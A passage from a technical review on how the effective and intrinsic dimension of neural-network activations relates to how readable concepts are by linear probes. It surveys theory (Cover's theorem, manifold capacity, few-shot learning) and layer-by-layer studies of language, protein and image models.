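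$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\gamma = 1$, a direction with variance 1 keeps half its weight, while a direction with variance 0.0001 keeps a ten-thousandth of it.

A shortage of labels has a similar effect, because a probe has to learn from examples which directions to ignore. The prototype classifier is a simple case. It averages the labelled examples of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer average, so its boundary is flat, like a linear probe's. The table gives its approximate accuracy on the 100-direction cloud with ten labelled examples per class.

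| Version of the cloud | PR | Best linear accuracy | Prototype classifier, ten examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 84.1% | 65% |
| Unrelated direction stretched a hundredfold | 1.02 | 84.1% | 50% |
| Concept direction stretched a hundredfold | 1.01 | 84.1% | 84% |

In the original cloud, the averages are slightly wrong in each of the 99 irrelevant directions, and together these errors tilt the boundary. Stretching one irrelevant direction makes its error dominate and reduces the classifier to chance. Stretching the concept's direction makes the other errors negligible. The first stretched cloud has the lowest accuracy in the table and the second has the highest, though their PRs are almost the same. Even with few labels, then, a researcher would need to know which directions hold the variance to predict accuracy from PR.

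Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance, as Vera did before training his probes, can undo some of this loss of accuracy. If the concept's direction and the stretched irrelevant one are each a single coordinate, rescaling raises the accuracy from 50% to about 58%. It doesn't restore the full 65% because the gap between the classes adds to the variance of the concept's coordinate, so rescaling shrinks that coordinate relative to the irrelevant ones that weren't stretched. If the stretched direction is spread over many coordinates, rescaling them separately does little.

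Scale also matters when there are fewer training examples than directions, which is common when the residual stream has thousands of coordinates. Many probes then fit the training labels perfectly, and fitting methods usually find one with small weights. Such a probe relies more on high-variance directions, even without an explicit penalty on large weights.

### Cover's counting theorem

Some theories nevertheless predict that high dimension helps a linear classifier. The oldest is a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, which Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, use as their starting point. It counts the ways in which a hyperplane through the origin can divide $P$ points in $N$ dimensions into two groups:

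$$C(P, N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \binom{P-1}{k}$$

The points must be in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. An offset adds one dimension to the count, so for four points in a plane, a probe with an offset has $N = 3$, and the formula gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the probe cannot produce the two labellings that group opposite corners together.

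When the number of points $P$ is large, the share of labellings that a hyperplane can produce jumps from almost none to almost all around $N = P/2$, where $N$ is the number of dimensions. For 1,000 points, the share is about 0.1% in 450 dimensions, exactly half in 500 and about 99.9% in 550.

This favours high dimension, but $N$ counts every direction in which the points differ at all, so it is not an effective dimension. Stretching one direction leaves $N$ at 100 while PR drops from 99 to 1.02. The theorem also concerns fitting labels to given points, including arbitrary labels such as Hewitt and Liang's random tags. In a residual stream of width 4,096, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 4,096 points in general position. That makes memorising easier but doesn't imply better accuracy on new texts.

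### Few-shot concept learning

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, do predict accuracy on new examples, and PR appears in their formula. They consider a prototype classifier that has seen $m$ examples of each of two classes, $a$ and $b$. Its error on new points from class $a$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio

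$$\mathrm{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\lVert \Delta x_0 \rVert^2 + (R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a m} + \dfrac{\lVert \Delta x_0 \cdot U_b \rVert^2}{m} + \lVert \Delta x_0 \cdot U_a \rVert^2}}$$

The terms describe the two class manifolds, the clouds of activations that all examples of each class produce:

- $\lVert \Delta x_0 \rVert^2$ is the signal, the squared distance between the class centres divided by $R_a^2$, the total variance within class $a$.
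- $(R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/m$ is a bias. The average of a few examples from a widely spread class tends to miss the true centre by more, so new points from that class look too far away. If class $a$ is the larger cloud, the term is negative and errors on $a$ increase.
- $D_a$ is the PR of class $a$'s manifold. The term $1/(D_a m)$ comes from the chance alignment between a new point's deviation from the centre and the error in the prototype. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a high $D_a$ keeps this noise small.
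- $\lVert \Delta x_0 \cdot U_b \rVert^2$ and $\lVert \Delta x_0 \cdot U_a \rVert^2$ are the signal–noise overlaps, which grow with the amount each class varies along the line between the centres.

When the dimension term is the main source of noise, doubling $D_a$ helps as much as doubling the number of labels. But that term shrinks as $1/m$, so high dimension helps only in few-shot learning, as Sorscher and colleagues point out. The last overlap doesn't shrink with more examples, because it comes from the spread of the test points. With unlimited examples, the signal-to-noise ratio becomes half the distance between the centres divided by the standard deviation along the line joining them. In the 100-direction example this ratio is 1, which again gives 84.1%.

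The formula also leaves out smaller terms. Kishida's *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a student's review of the theory, gives the full variance, including noise from directions along which both classes vary. Kishida reports that this noise is small for real image classes. It is not small in the 100-direction example, because the two classes vary in exactly the same directions. There, the short formula predicts 70% accuracy from ten examples per class, while the full formula gives the correct 65%. The short formula could be similarly inaccurate for sentences built from shared templates.

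Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, an image-recognition network, using 1,000 classes of object that it had not seen in training. Prototypes from five examples distinguished pairs of these classes with 98.6% accuracy, and prototypes from one example did so with 92.0% accuracy. Predicted and measured errors agreed closely across pairs.

Their layer-by-layer results give less support to the idea that a peak in dimension marks the best layer. In the trained image networks, $D_a$ grew sharply in the early layers and shrank again in the late ones, while few-shot error fell fairly steadily through the final layers. Accuracy kept improving after dimension began to fall because the class centres moved apart. Recordings from macaques showed the same trend in accuracy but the opposite pattern in dimension. Dimension was lowest in V4, an intermediate visual area, and rose again in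 the inferotemporal cortex, a later area that represents objects. Accuracy rose from just above chance in a simulated early visual area to 69% in V4 and 84% in the inferotemporal cortex.

Accuracy also tracks different geometric properties in different systems. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, applied the theory to a large set of human brain scans. Differences in accuracy between visual areas tracked the distance between class centres, whereas differences across most layers of deep networks tracked dimension. Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the analysis to Llama 3 8B. They report geometric properties, and changes in them across layers, that are unique to language models, so the profile of an image network is a poor guide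 to that of a language model.

### Manifold capacity

In Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky's theory, class manifolds are easier to separate linearly when their dimension is low. They assign each manifold to one of two groups by a coin toss, then ask how many manifolds a hyperplane can separate with every point on the correct side. For $P$ manifolds in $N$ dimensions, the capacity $\alpha$ is the largest ratio $P/N$ at which such a hyperplane very probably exists.

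If each manifold shrinks to a point, Cover's theorem gives a capacity of 2. At the other extreme, each manifold is a flat space of $D$ dimensions that extends without limit. A hyperplane can keep such a space on one side only by running parallel to all $D$ of its directions. Together the manifolds use up $PD$ dimensions, and in the $N - PD$ that remain each of them has collapsed to a point. By Cover's theorem, the hyperplane can separate them as long as $P$ is below $2(N - PD)$, so

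$$\alpha = \frac{2}{1 + 2D}$$

In a layer of width 4,096, a hyperplane could separate into two classes about 8,192 points, 390 unbounded 10-dimensional manifolds, or 41 unbounded 100-dimensional manifolds.

Real manifolds are bounded and lie between these extremes. Chung and colleagues analyse them using anchor points. The hyperplane with the widest margin between the two groups depends on at most one point from each manifold, its anchor point, which can lie on the manifold or elsewhere in its convex hull (the region between its points). The anchor point changes when the other manifolds move or change groups. The effective radius $R_M$ measures how far a manifold's anchor points spread relative to the distance between centres, and the effective dimension $D_M$ measures how many directions they spread over. $D_M$ differs from the manifold's PR, and for many realistic manifolds it is much smaller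 than a dimension computed from the variances.

The derivation assumes many manifolds with random positions and orientations, and it uses methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) repeats the calculation with a more complete method and confirms the capacity. When $R_M\sqrt{D_M}$ is well above 1, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give the approximation

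$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R_M^{-2}}{D_M}$$

so halving the dimension doubles the capacity.

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured these quantities in three image networks. In one of them, AlexNet, $D_M$ fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layers, and $R_M$ fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. With these rounded values, the approximation gives a roughly sevenfold increase in capacity, and the fall in dimension alone accounts for a factor of four. The same architecture with random weights showed very little improvement.

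To separate the effects of dimension and radius, Cohen and colleagues computed the capacity of balls that had each layer's measured dimension but kept the pixel layer's radius. These balls had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last. Capacity improved only slightly for balls with the measured radius and the pixel layer's dimension. Capacity from a direct numerical search agreed well with the theory, even though real classes violate some of its assumptions.

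Dimension rose in the middle layers, measured by both PR and $D_M$, but capacity was highest at the end of the network. The layers where class manifolds had the most dimensions were again not the best for a linear classifier.

Capacity and accuracy on new examples are different measures, which Li and colleagues connect through the margin, the distance between the hyperplane and the nearest anchor points. They treat the margin as a proxy for test accuracy. For a fixed number of classes, a larger dimension reduces the margin if the radius stays the same. In ResNet, the margin grew about sevenfold from the pixels to the last layer.

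### The whole cloud, one class manifold and the class centres

Much of the disagreement between these theories arises because they describe the dimension of different clouds of activations. The covariance of the pooled activations from all classes is the average covariance within a class plus the covariance of the class centres, so a single PR for the whole cloud mixes the two.

Suppose a dataset has 101 equally common classes. In layer A, each class varies in 10 directions and the class centres vary in 100 others, with a variance of 1 in every direction. In layer B, each class varies in 100 directions and the centres vary in the other 10, again with a variance of 1 in each. Both layers have a PR of 110. In layer A, a linear probe can separate any split of the 101 classes into two groups without error. In layer B, if the centres are in general position, it can separate fewer than one in $10^{16}$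 of these splits, by Cover's formula.

Cover's theorem and manifold capacity are therefore compatible. For a linear classifier to handle many different groupings, each class should vary along few dimensions, while the class centres should spread across many. Cohen and colleagues found evidence for both. In trained networks, correlations between class centres fell from layer to layer, and randomising the centres while preserving each manifold's shape increased capacity, especially in early layers. Centres that cluster along a few shared directions are harder to separate into arbitrary groups, but a linear classifier may still be able to read a particular concept if it follows one of those directions.

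The conflict between capacity and few-shot learning is harder to resolve, because both concern the class manifold. Part of the conflict arises because the tasks differ. The few-shot theory measures the average error in separating two classes whose centres the classifier has to estimate from a few examples. Capacity requires every point of many classes, even the extreme ones, to be on the correct side of a hyperplane, and assumes that the whole of each manifold is available when the hyperplane is chosen. Sorscher and colleagues see the rest of the conflict as a real trade-off between learning new concepts quickly and storing many familiar ones, and leave it to future research.

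A linear probe for one concept usually falls outside both regimes. It separates only two classes, while a typical layer has thousands of coordinates. It also often has hundreds of labelled examples per class, which makes the term $1/(D_a m)$ small. Its accuracy then depends mainly on how far apart the class centres are and how much each class varies in the directions that separate them.

Elmoznino and Bonner provide the main evidence in favour of high dimension in the whole cloud. They computed the effective dimension of 568 convolutional layers from their responses to 10,000 natural images, without dividing the images by class. Layers with higher dimension better predicted how macaque and human visual cortex responded to new images, even after the researchers controlled for depth and number of parameters. Higher dimension was also associated with better learning of new image categories.

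Predicting cortical activity, however, requires a layer to represent every direction that matters to a whole set of neurons or brain locations. The macaque data alone covered 168 recording sites. A layer that represents only a few directions well would predict most of these sites badly but could still represent a particular concept perfectly. The result supports the idea that high-dimensional layers offer more possible linear readouts, but it gives less reason to expect them to be best for any one concept, because real concepts can occupy very few directions.

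The choice of cloud also helps explain why Elmoznino and Bonner, who measured the whole cloud, found that dimension tends to increase with depth, while Sorscher and colleagues, who measured single classes, found that it falls in late layers. As classes contract and their centres spread into new directions, the dimension of the whole cloud can rise while the dimension of each class falls. The two groups also sampled different layers and processed the activations differently, so the choice of cloud is probably only part of the reason.

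In studies of language models, a layer's PR usually describes the whole cloud. Vera pools all the benchmark questions in a condition. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024), which measures ID instead of PR, pools 10,000 text sequences at a time from books, web text or Wikipedia. The predictions of the few-shot and capacity theories depend on class manifolds and their centres, which a researcher can measure only with labelled examples. A profile computed from unlabelled text would make layer selection easier, but it doesn't contain these quantities.

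## Studies that measure dimension and probe accuracy layer by layer

The strongest evidence linking dimension to readability comes from Cheng and colleagues, who measured intrinsic dimension (ID) and classification accuracy at every layer of five language models: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. The models have 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, and all have 32 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096, so their depth profiles are easy to compare.

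### A peak in ID, usually between layers 6 and 20

Cheng and colleagues measured ID on 20-token sequences from novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, which mixes web pages, code, books and research papers. They drew 50,000 sequences from each of the three sources, split them into batches of 10,000 and kept the vector at the last token of each sequence. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results for Pythia and OPT.

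They estimated ID with GRIDE, chose a neighbour rank at which the estimate was roughly stable, and used it for every layer of a given model and corpus. Halving or doubling the rank hardly changed the profiles, so the peak is unlikely to come from measuring different layers at different scales.

ID was on the order of ten, far below the 4,096 available coordinates. In four of the models it began to rise steeply around layer 6 or 7, and the high phase was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT the high phase came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak near the end, lower than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high.

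When the researchers shuffled the words of each corpus, ID stayed low at every layer. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each word but destroys grammar and meaning, so the peak depends on the model processing the text as language. The peak also depends on training, since untrained models had none and Pythia's saved checkpoints showed it growing during training.

The peak layers also reorganise the cloud of points. Cheng and colleagues found each text's nearest neighbour at one layer, then checked how that neighbour ranked by distance at another. Texts that were neighbours at the ID peak were often far apart in the first layer. Across models, however, the peak layers tended to have the same texts as neighbours. This comparison uses no labels, so it cannot show which concepts the new arrangement makes readable.

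Models with earlier peaks also tended to predict text better. Surprisal is the average negative log probability a model gives to the next token, so lower values mean better prediction. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, surprisal had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the layer where the peak began (p = 0.01) and −0.46 with the peak's height (p = 0.09).

Both p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 15 points come from only five models and each model's peak began at nearly the same layer on all three corpora. OPT's peak is much later than the other models', so its three points could account for much of the first correlation. Comparing whole models also doesn't show which layer of a given model is best for a probe.

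### What classifiers could read at the peak

Cheng and colleagues tested five properties of sentences from an existing probing benchmark. Two are surface properties, the sentence's length and which of 1,000 words it contains. The other three require some grasp of grammar or meaning, with a classifier having to detect whether two neighbouring words have swapped places, whether two clauses are in the wrong order, or whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb.

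On the three abstract tasks, accuracy reached or neared its maximum within the ID peak, then mostly stayed level. In OPT, accuracy and ID both rose later. Among the surface properties, accuracy on sentence length began to fall sharply at or just before the start of the peak. Word content became harder to recover after the first few layers, then somewhat easier again after the peak, perhaps because the model was preparing to output a specific word.

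The classifiers for all five properties were MLPs with 200 hidden units, so these results don't show how well a linear probe could read the properties. The researchers did train linear probes for two other labels, the sentiment of 25,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 30,588 online comments. Accuracy on both levelled off within the ID peak in all five models and stayed high afterwards. The researchers computed the ID profile from the three general corpora, not from the reviews or comments, which makes the agreement more useful for locating concepts with unlabelled text.

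These results support the looser reading of "coincide", in which probe accuracy first gets close to its maximum near the layer where intrinsic dimension peaks. They do not show that accuracy is highest at that layer, and for surface properties the relation is reversed.

Even the match in onset is only approximate, because the peak is a range of layers. Cheng and colleagues start the peak where the rising dimension reaches about the same value as it has at the inflection point on the way down, which is where they end it. A range from layer 6 to layer 20 covers almost half of a 32-layer network, so an accuracy curve that levelled off at a random layer would do so inside the range almost half the time. OPT is a stricter test because its peak covers only about seven layers and lies much deeper. Its accuracy curves shifted with the peak, as the claim predicts, but this result comes from only one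 model.

The choice of tasks also matters. Cheng and colleagues dropped three of the benchmark's tasks because accuracy was near its ceiling at every layer. These tasks tested verb tense, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the object is singular or plural. They suspected that the classifiers were using accidental cues in the data. If the accuracy was genuine, though, a classifier can read these concepts equally well at layers with low ID and high ID.

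To check that the MLPs were not too flexible, the researchers retrained them on shuffled labels. Accuracy fell to chance at every layer, and they concluded that accuracy in their experiments was equivalent to selectivity. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's random tags, which a flexible probe could memorise and apply to new sentences. Shuffled sentence labels contain no pattern that carries over, so even a very flexible probe would score at chance on held-out sentences.

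### Proteins and images

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. They instead found the most semantic information after the first peak in intrinsic dimension, where the dimension had fallen to a low value.

Researchers had already seen ID rise and fall across the layers of image classifiers. In 2019, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues reported a hunchback-shaped profile in convolutional networks, and Recanatesi and colleagues described a similar expansion and compression. According to Valeriani and colleagues, the networks in the Ansuini study ended with an ID between 13 and 24, and this final ID correlated with the network's accuracy. A classifier's last layers separate the labelled classes, so class structure should be clearest there. A model trained to reconstruct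 its input has to recover fine detail at the end, so Valeriani and colleagues expected its middle layers to hold the richest semantic information.

Their protein models were three sizes of ESM-2, which learns to fill in missing amino acids. ID, estimated with TwoNN, peaked in the first third of the network at about 20, 25 and 32, from the smallest model to the largest. It then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again at the end. The image models were three sizes of Image GPT, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. Their ID peaked early at about 25, 28 and 32. In the two larger models, it fell to a minimum of about 22 at 40% of the depth, then rose to a second, shallower peak.

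To measure semantic content, the researchers averaged each sequence's token vectors into a single point, then computed the share of each point's nearest neighbours that had the same label. Proteins were labelled by superfamily, a group with a common ancestor, and the researchers excluded close relatives. For proteins, the share grew smoothly during the ID peak, levelled off at about 0.8 where ID was low and fell to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images, which were labelled with 300 object classes, the share was highest at about 40% of the depth, where it reached only 0.15 in the smallest model and 0.35 in the largest.

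### Why the peak and the minimum could both be right

Cheng and colleagues suggest that two differences in method partly explain the disagreement. They kept the last token's vector and trained classifiers, whereas Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and compared nearest neighbours.

The effect of averaging is hard to judge. The last token's vector is used to predict the next word, while an average removes much of what is specific to any one position. Valeriani and colleagues tested averaging on a convolutional image network and found that it lowered ID without changing the shape of the profile, but a language model might respond differently.

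The decoder probably matters more. Suppose two classes have means at +2 and −2 along one direction, and both have a variance of 1 along that direction and along each of $n$ irrelevant ones. The best linear probe scores 97.7% for any $n$ because it gives the irrelevant directions no weight, whereas distances between points include all of them. The table shows how often a given point is closer to a random point from its own class than to a random point from the other class.

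| Irrelevant directions | ID | Best linear accuracy | Same-class point is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 97.7% | 56% |
| 100 | 101 | 97.7% | 67% |
| 10 | 11 | 97.7% | 85% |

A network could therefore make a concept linearly readable while ID is high, then remove irrelevant variation in later layers. Linear accuracy would level off during the ID peak, and agreement among neighbours would keep improving as ID fell. Both groups' findings would then hold for the same model. Running both decoders on the same activations would test this explanation, but neither group did so.

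The kind of data probably does not explain the whole difference. In a preliminary test by Valeriani and colleagues on Llama 2 70B, using labelled film-review sentences, neighbouring representations shared a sentiment label most often at the first local minimum of ID, about 30% of the way through the network. Cheng and colleagues also studied models processing text, but the accuracy of linear sentiment probes levelled off within the ID peak. However, the Llama 2 profile had three peaks and two minima, unlike the simpler profile of the protein models.

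Some of the disagreement also comes from where each group marks the end of the peak. Cheng and colleagues include part of the downward slope, up to the inflection point. In the protein and image models, semantic information emerged gradually as ID declined. If probe accuracy levelled off halfway down the slope, Cheng and colleagues would place that point within the peak, while the other group would place it in the compression phase.

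### Sentence structure and the removal of layers

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 study, examines specific features of grammar. The researchers measured ID with TwoNN in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They first located the usual ID peak using 100-word passages from Wikipedia and repeated the three abstract MLP tasks. Accuracy again tended to reach its maximum within the peak, though they describe the results as somewhat noisy.

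They then compared pairs of sentences that differed in one respect. In one set, the sentences joined four clauses with either "and" or "that", as in "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting". Using "that" nests each clause inside the one before it. The ID profiles of the two kinds of sentence overlapped in the early layers and separated within the usual ID peak or just before it, except in Qwen 2.5, where they separated much earlier. From then on, the nested sentences had the higher ID. The gap was smaller with three clauses and slight or absent with two.

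Other contrasts didn't coincide with the peak. Sentences with a clause embedded in the middle, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", had a higher ID than versions with the clause at the end. This difference appeared in early layers and usually disappeared by the ID peak. In four of the six models, it then reversed. Ambiguous sentences had a slightly higher ID than unambiguous ones in most layers. The layer where a difference in ID first appears thus depends on the kind of complexity, and it is linked to the peak only for the nested sentences.

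A difference in ID also does not measure readability. Two clouds of points can have the same ID and still be perfectly separable. Because the two versions of the four-clause sentences contain different conjunctions, a linear probe might tell them apart well before the layer where their ID profiles separate. Baroni and colleagues did not train probes for this contrast.

They tested whether the peak layers affect the model's output by removing one layer at a time and counting how often the model still predicted the same next token for the four-clause sentences. In four of the six models, removing layers within the ID peak changed the prediction noticeably more often than removing the layers around them. In Qwen 2.5, the effect came just after the peak and only for nested sentences. In Gemma 2, it came late in the peak but was stronger for the sentences joined by "and", contrary to the general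 pattern. This experiment shows that many models rely on their peak layers, but not that they rely on the high dimension, because removing a layer removes everything it computes.

### Multiple-choice answers and the logit lens

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, compared how intrinsic dimension (ID) changes across layers with where a model's answer becomes visible. They gave 28 models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, cause and effect, and sentiment. At each layer, they estimated ID at the last token using TwoNN, GRIDE and an older maximum-likelihood method. To measure accuracy, they applied the logit lens to the residual stream and checked whether the correct option scored highest.

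For most models, intrinsic dimension (ID) peaked at or just before the layer where accuracy rose sharply. The pattern was clearest on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, where accuracy jumped as ID fell from its peak. The peak appeared only on tasks where the model did substantially better than the baseline, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that the peak depends on the model processing meaningful text.

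The evidence is less relevant to linear probes than it first appears. A linear probe might recover the answer well before the logit lens can show it. The researchers also measured ID and accuracy on different sets of points. The hump in ID was clear in the MLP outputs, the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream, but they measured accuracy on the residual stream itself, where ID changed more smoothly.

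Their results also vary by task. On the science questions in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Joshi and colleagues describe a flatter ID profile and a steady rise in accuracy, but say the sharpest increase in accuracy always follows the ID peak. On simple arithmetic, the larger Pythia models showed almost the opposite pattern, with accuracy starting to rise immediately after ID reached a low point. The researchers call the relation correlational and say the ID peak's tendency to come first is only a weak hint of a causal order.

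They also checked whether ID at the last layer predicts how well a model performs, as earlier work on image classifiers had suggested. Llama models with a lower final ID tended to be more accurate on several datasets, but the strength of the correlation varied widely. The correlation disappeared across all models that beat the baseline.

### Predicting brain activity from captions

A linear decoder can also do best after the high-ID phase. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of eight people who had looked at 906 photographs. They combined existing human captions with captions from five vision-language models and passed them all through five language models. They then used ridge regression, a linear method, to predict the response of each small region of visual cortex from the caption's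 vector at each layer.

The two best language models were Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, both fine-tuned to produce vectors that represent the meaning of a text. In both, prediction was most accurate immediately after the last phase of high ID, in layers 26–29 of Qwen3 and layers 31–35 of KaLM. The difference in timing does not come from the estimator, because Bavaresco and colleagues estimated ID with GRIDE, as Cheng and colleagues did. It also cannot come from a nearest-neighbour decoder, because ridge regression is linear.

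Other differences could explain it. Before the regression, the researchers reduced each vector with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance. If they kept the same number of components at every layer, layers that spread their variance over many directions would have lost more information, and prediction there would look worse. As in Elmoznino and Bonner's study, predicting cortical activity also draws on more directions than reading one concept does. When a profile has several high phases, researchers can also compare more than one peak with the accuracy curve.

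The best layer also changed with the method of comparison. Bavaresco and colleagues checked whether photographs that produced similar brain activity had captions with similar vectors. In Qwen3, the match was closest at layer 24, soon after the high-ID phase, for brain areas that respond to faces and bodies, and at layer 31 for areas that respond to places. The gap was wider in KaLM, where the match for places was closest at layer 46. A single ID profile therefore could not have located the best layer for both kinds of brain area.

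### Linear probes and effective rank

The studies described so far all measure ID. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) combines linear probes with effective rank, a variance-based measure, in 21 models. Six are transformers, nine are state-space models or similar designs, and six are hybrids of the two. State-space models and similar designs compress the text they have read into a fixed-size state instead of attending back to earlier tokens.

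The probes predict where in a prompt the answer lies, using the residual stream at the prompt's last token. In one task, the prompt lists 35 key-value pairs, and the model must give the value for one key. The pair with that key can be in any of 11 positions, so chance accuracy is 9.1%. In the other task, one of 13 documents contains the answer to a question. That document can be in any of seven positions, so chance accuracy is 14.3%.

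Accuracy peaked before the output layer in all 42 combinations of model and task. In 35 of them, the peak was between one-third and two-thirds of the way through the network. The exceptions include both tasks in Qwen 2.5 32B, the largest model, where accuracy peaked at layers 45 and 55 of 64. These results agree with the general finding that middle layers are best. They also mean that a method based on dimension has to do better than simply probing the middle third, which would usually include the best layer.

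Some of the peaks in accuracy are only slightly higher than the accuracy at the last layer. On the key-value task, Llama 3.1 8B reached 100% at layer 10 of 32 and still scored 99.8% at the last layer. The choice of layer mattered much more on the document task, where its accuracy fell from 75.8% at layer 15 to 51.9% at the last layer.

Hoang and colleagues correlated effective rank with probe accuracy over the layers of each model. The Spearman correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 combinations of transformer and task, with a median of about 0.55. This is the most direct support in these studies for a link between a variance-based measure and linear readability. But any two curves that change smoothly with depth are likely to correlate somewhat. Spearman correlation also compares only how the layers rank on each measure, so it ignores how much each measure changes. On average over seven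 datasets, the transformers kept 87.3% of their peak effective rank at the output. On the document task, mean accuracy for five of them fell from 68.2% to 40.9%, a much larger relative drop.

The correlation was less consistent in the other architectures. In Mamba 2.8B, a state-space model, it was −0.30 on the key-value task and 0.49 on the document task. Of the six hybrids, three had a positive correlation on the key-value task and three had a negative one. A high rank also doesn't require learned structure. When the researchers replaced many of the learned weights with random Gaussian ones, the mean rank at the output rose from 0.274 to 0.705 of its maximum in state-space models, but fell from 0.416 to 0.233 in transformers.

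The two measurements also describe different sets of vectors. Hoang and colleagues used singular values to compute effective rank over the tokens of a single text, while the probe used the last tokens of different prompts. A probe with 11 classes uses at most ten independent directions, and these can separate the classes well even if the tokens within each text vary along few directions. For example, Mamba2 and a hybrid version with added attention layers were trained on the same data. On the key-value task, their effective rank at the output fell to 10.0% and 11.7% of its peak, respectively, but the probe scored 55.1% on Mamba2's last layer and 90.8% on the hybrid's.

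The table compares where accuracy levelled off or peaked in each study with where dimension was highest.

| Study | Dimension measure | Decoder and target | Accuracy relative to the dimension peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | ID, last token | Linear probe: sentiment, toxicity | Levels off within the peak, then stays high |
| Cheng and colleagues | ID, last token | MLP: grammar and meaning | Levels off within the peak, then mostly stays high |
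| Cheng and colleagues | ID, last token | MLP: sentence length, word content | Highest before the peak |
| Valeriani and colleagues | ID, average over tokens | Nearest neighbours: protein family, image class | Highest after the first peak, where ID is low |
| Baroni and colleagues | ID, last token | MLP: grammar and meaning | Reaches its maximum within the peak, with some noise |
| Joshi and colleagues | ID of MLP outputs, last token | Logit lens: multiple-choice answers | Rises sharply at the peak or just after it |
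| Joshi and colleagues | ID of residual stream, last token | Model's own output matrix: arithmetic | Begins to rise just after a low point in ID |
| Bavaresco and colleagues | ID of caption vectors | Ridge regression: brain activity | Highest just after the last high-ID phase |
| Hoang and colleagues | Effective rank over the tokens of one text | Linear probe: position of the answer | Usually highest in the middle third; correlates positively with rank in 11 of 12 transformer–task combinations |

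## How the participation ratio changes with depth, and the effect of very large activations

In many language models, PR and effective rank are lowest in the middle layers, often the same layers where Cheng and colleagues found the highest ID. The main cause is a few tokens, usually including the first, whose activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. A token adds to the covariance in proportion to its squared distance from the mean, so one extreme token can outweigh a thousand ordinary ones, whereas a nearest-neighbour estimate gives it the same weight as any other point.

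### Valleys, peaks and flat profiles

*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) gave an early description of the pattern using anisotropy, the share $p_1$ of the total variance that lies along the direction with the most variance. It plotted anisotropy by layer for text from English Wikipedia. The curve was bell-shaped in decoders, which predict the next token as GPT-2 does, and roughly uniform in encoders, which read a text in both directions. Anisotropy in decoders also rose during training, while their intrinsic dimension first grew and then shrank.

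When anisotropy ($p_1$) rises and then falls with depth, effective dimension has a valley, because stable rank is $1/p_1$ and PR always lies between $1/p_1$ and $1/p_1^2$. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports anisotropies above 0.9 in the middle layers, so PR there is below 1.24. The paper measures the entropy of the spectrum, whose exponential is the effective rank, and finds a valley in models from five families.

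In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) computed the participation ratio and effective rank for eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. All eight had a bottleneck in the middle layers, and the Qwen models also had a peak before it.

Other studies report different shapes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counts the components needed to explain 50% to 90% of the variance. One or two were enough in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Llama 3 8B and OLMo needed hundreds at every depth. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) uses both intrinsic dimension and effective rank. It reports that representations in decoders expand and then contract strongly at the final layer, while those in an encoder compress in the middle. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via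 PCA*, usually found the highest counts in the middle layers when examining the insides of the MLPs in 58 models.

| Profile over depth | Measure | Models | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp valley in the middle, expansion near the end | Entropy of the uncentred spectrum, all tokens of a prompt | Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma, Bloom | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues |
| Valley in the middle, with an earlier peak in Qwen | PR and effective rank, pooled tokens | Llama, Mistral, Qwen | Chakraborty and colleagues |
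| One or two components in the middle layers | Components for 50–90% of variance | GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B | *Model Internal Sleuthing* |
| Hundreds of components at every depth | Components for 50–90% of variance | Llama 3 8B, OLMo | *Model Internal Sleuthing* |
| Mild decline, with 87% of the peak left at the output | Effective rank, tokens of one text | Transformers, on average | Hoang and colleagues |
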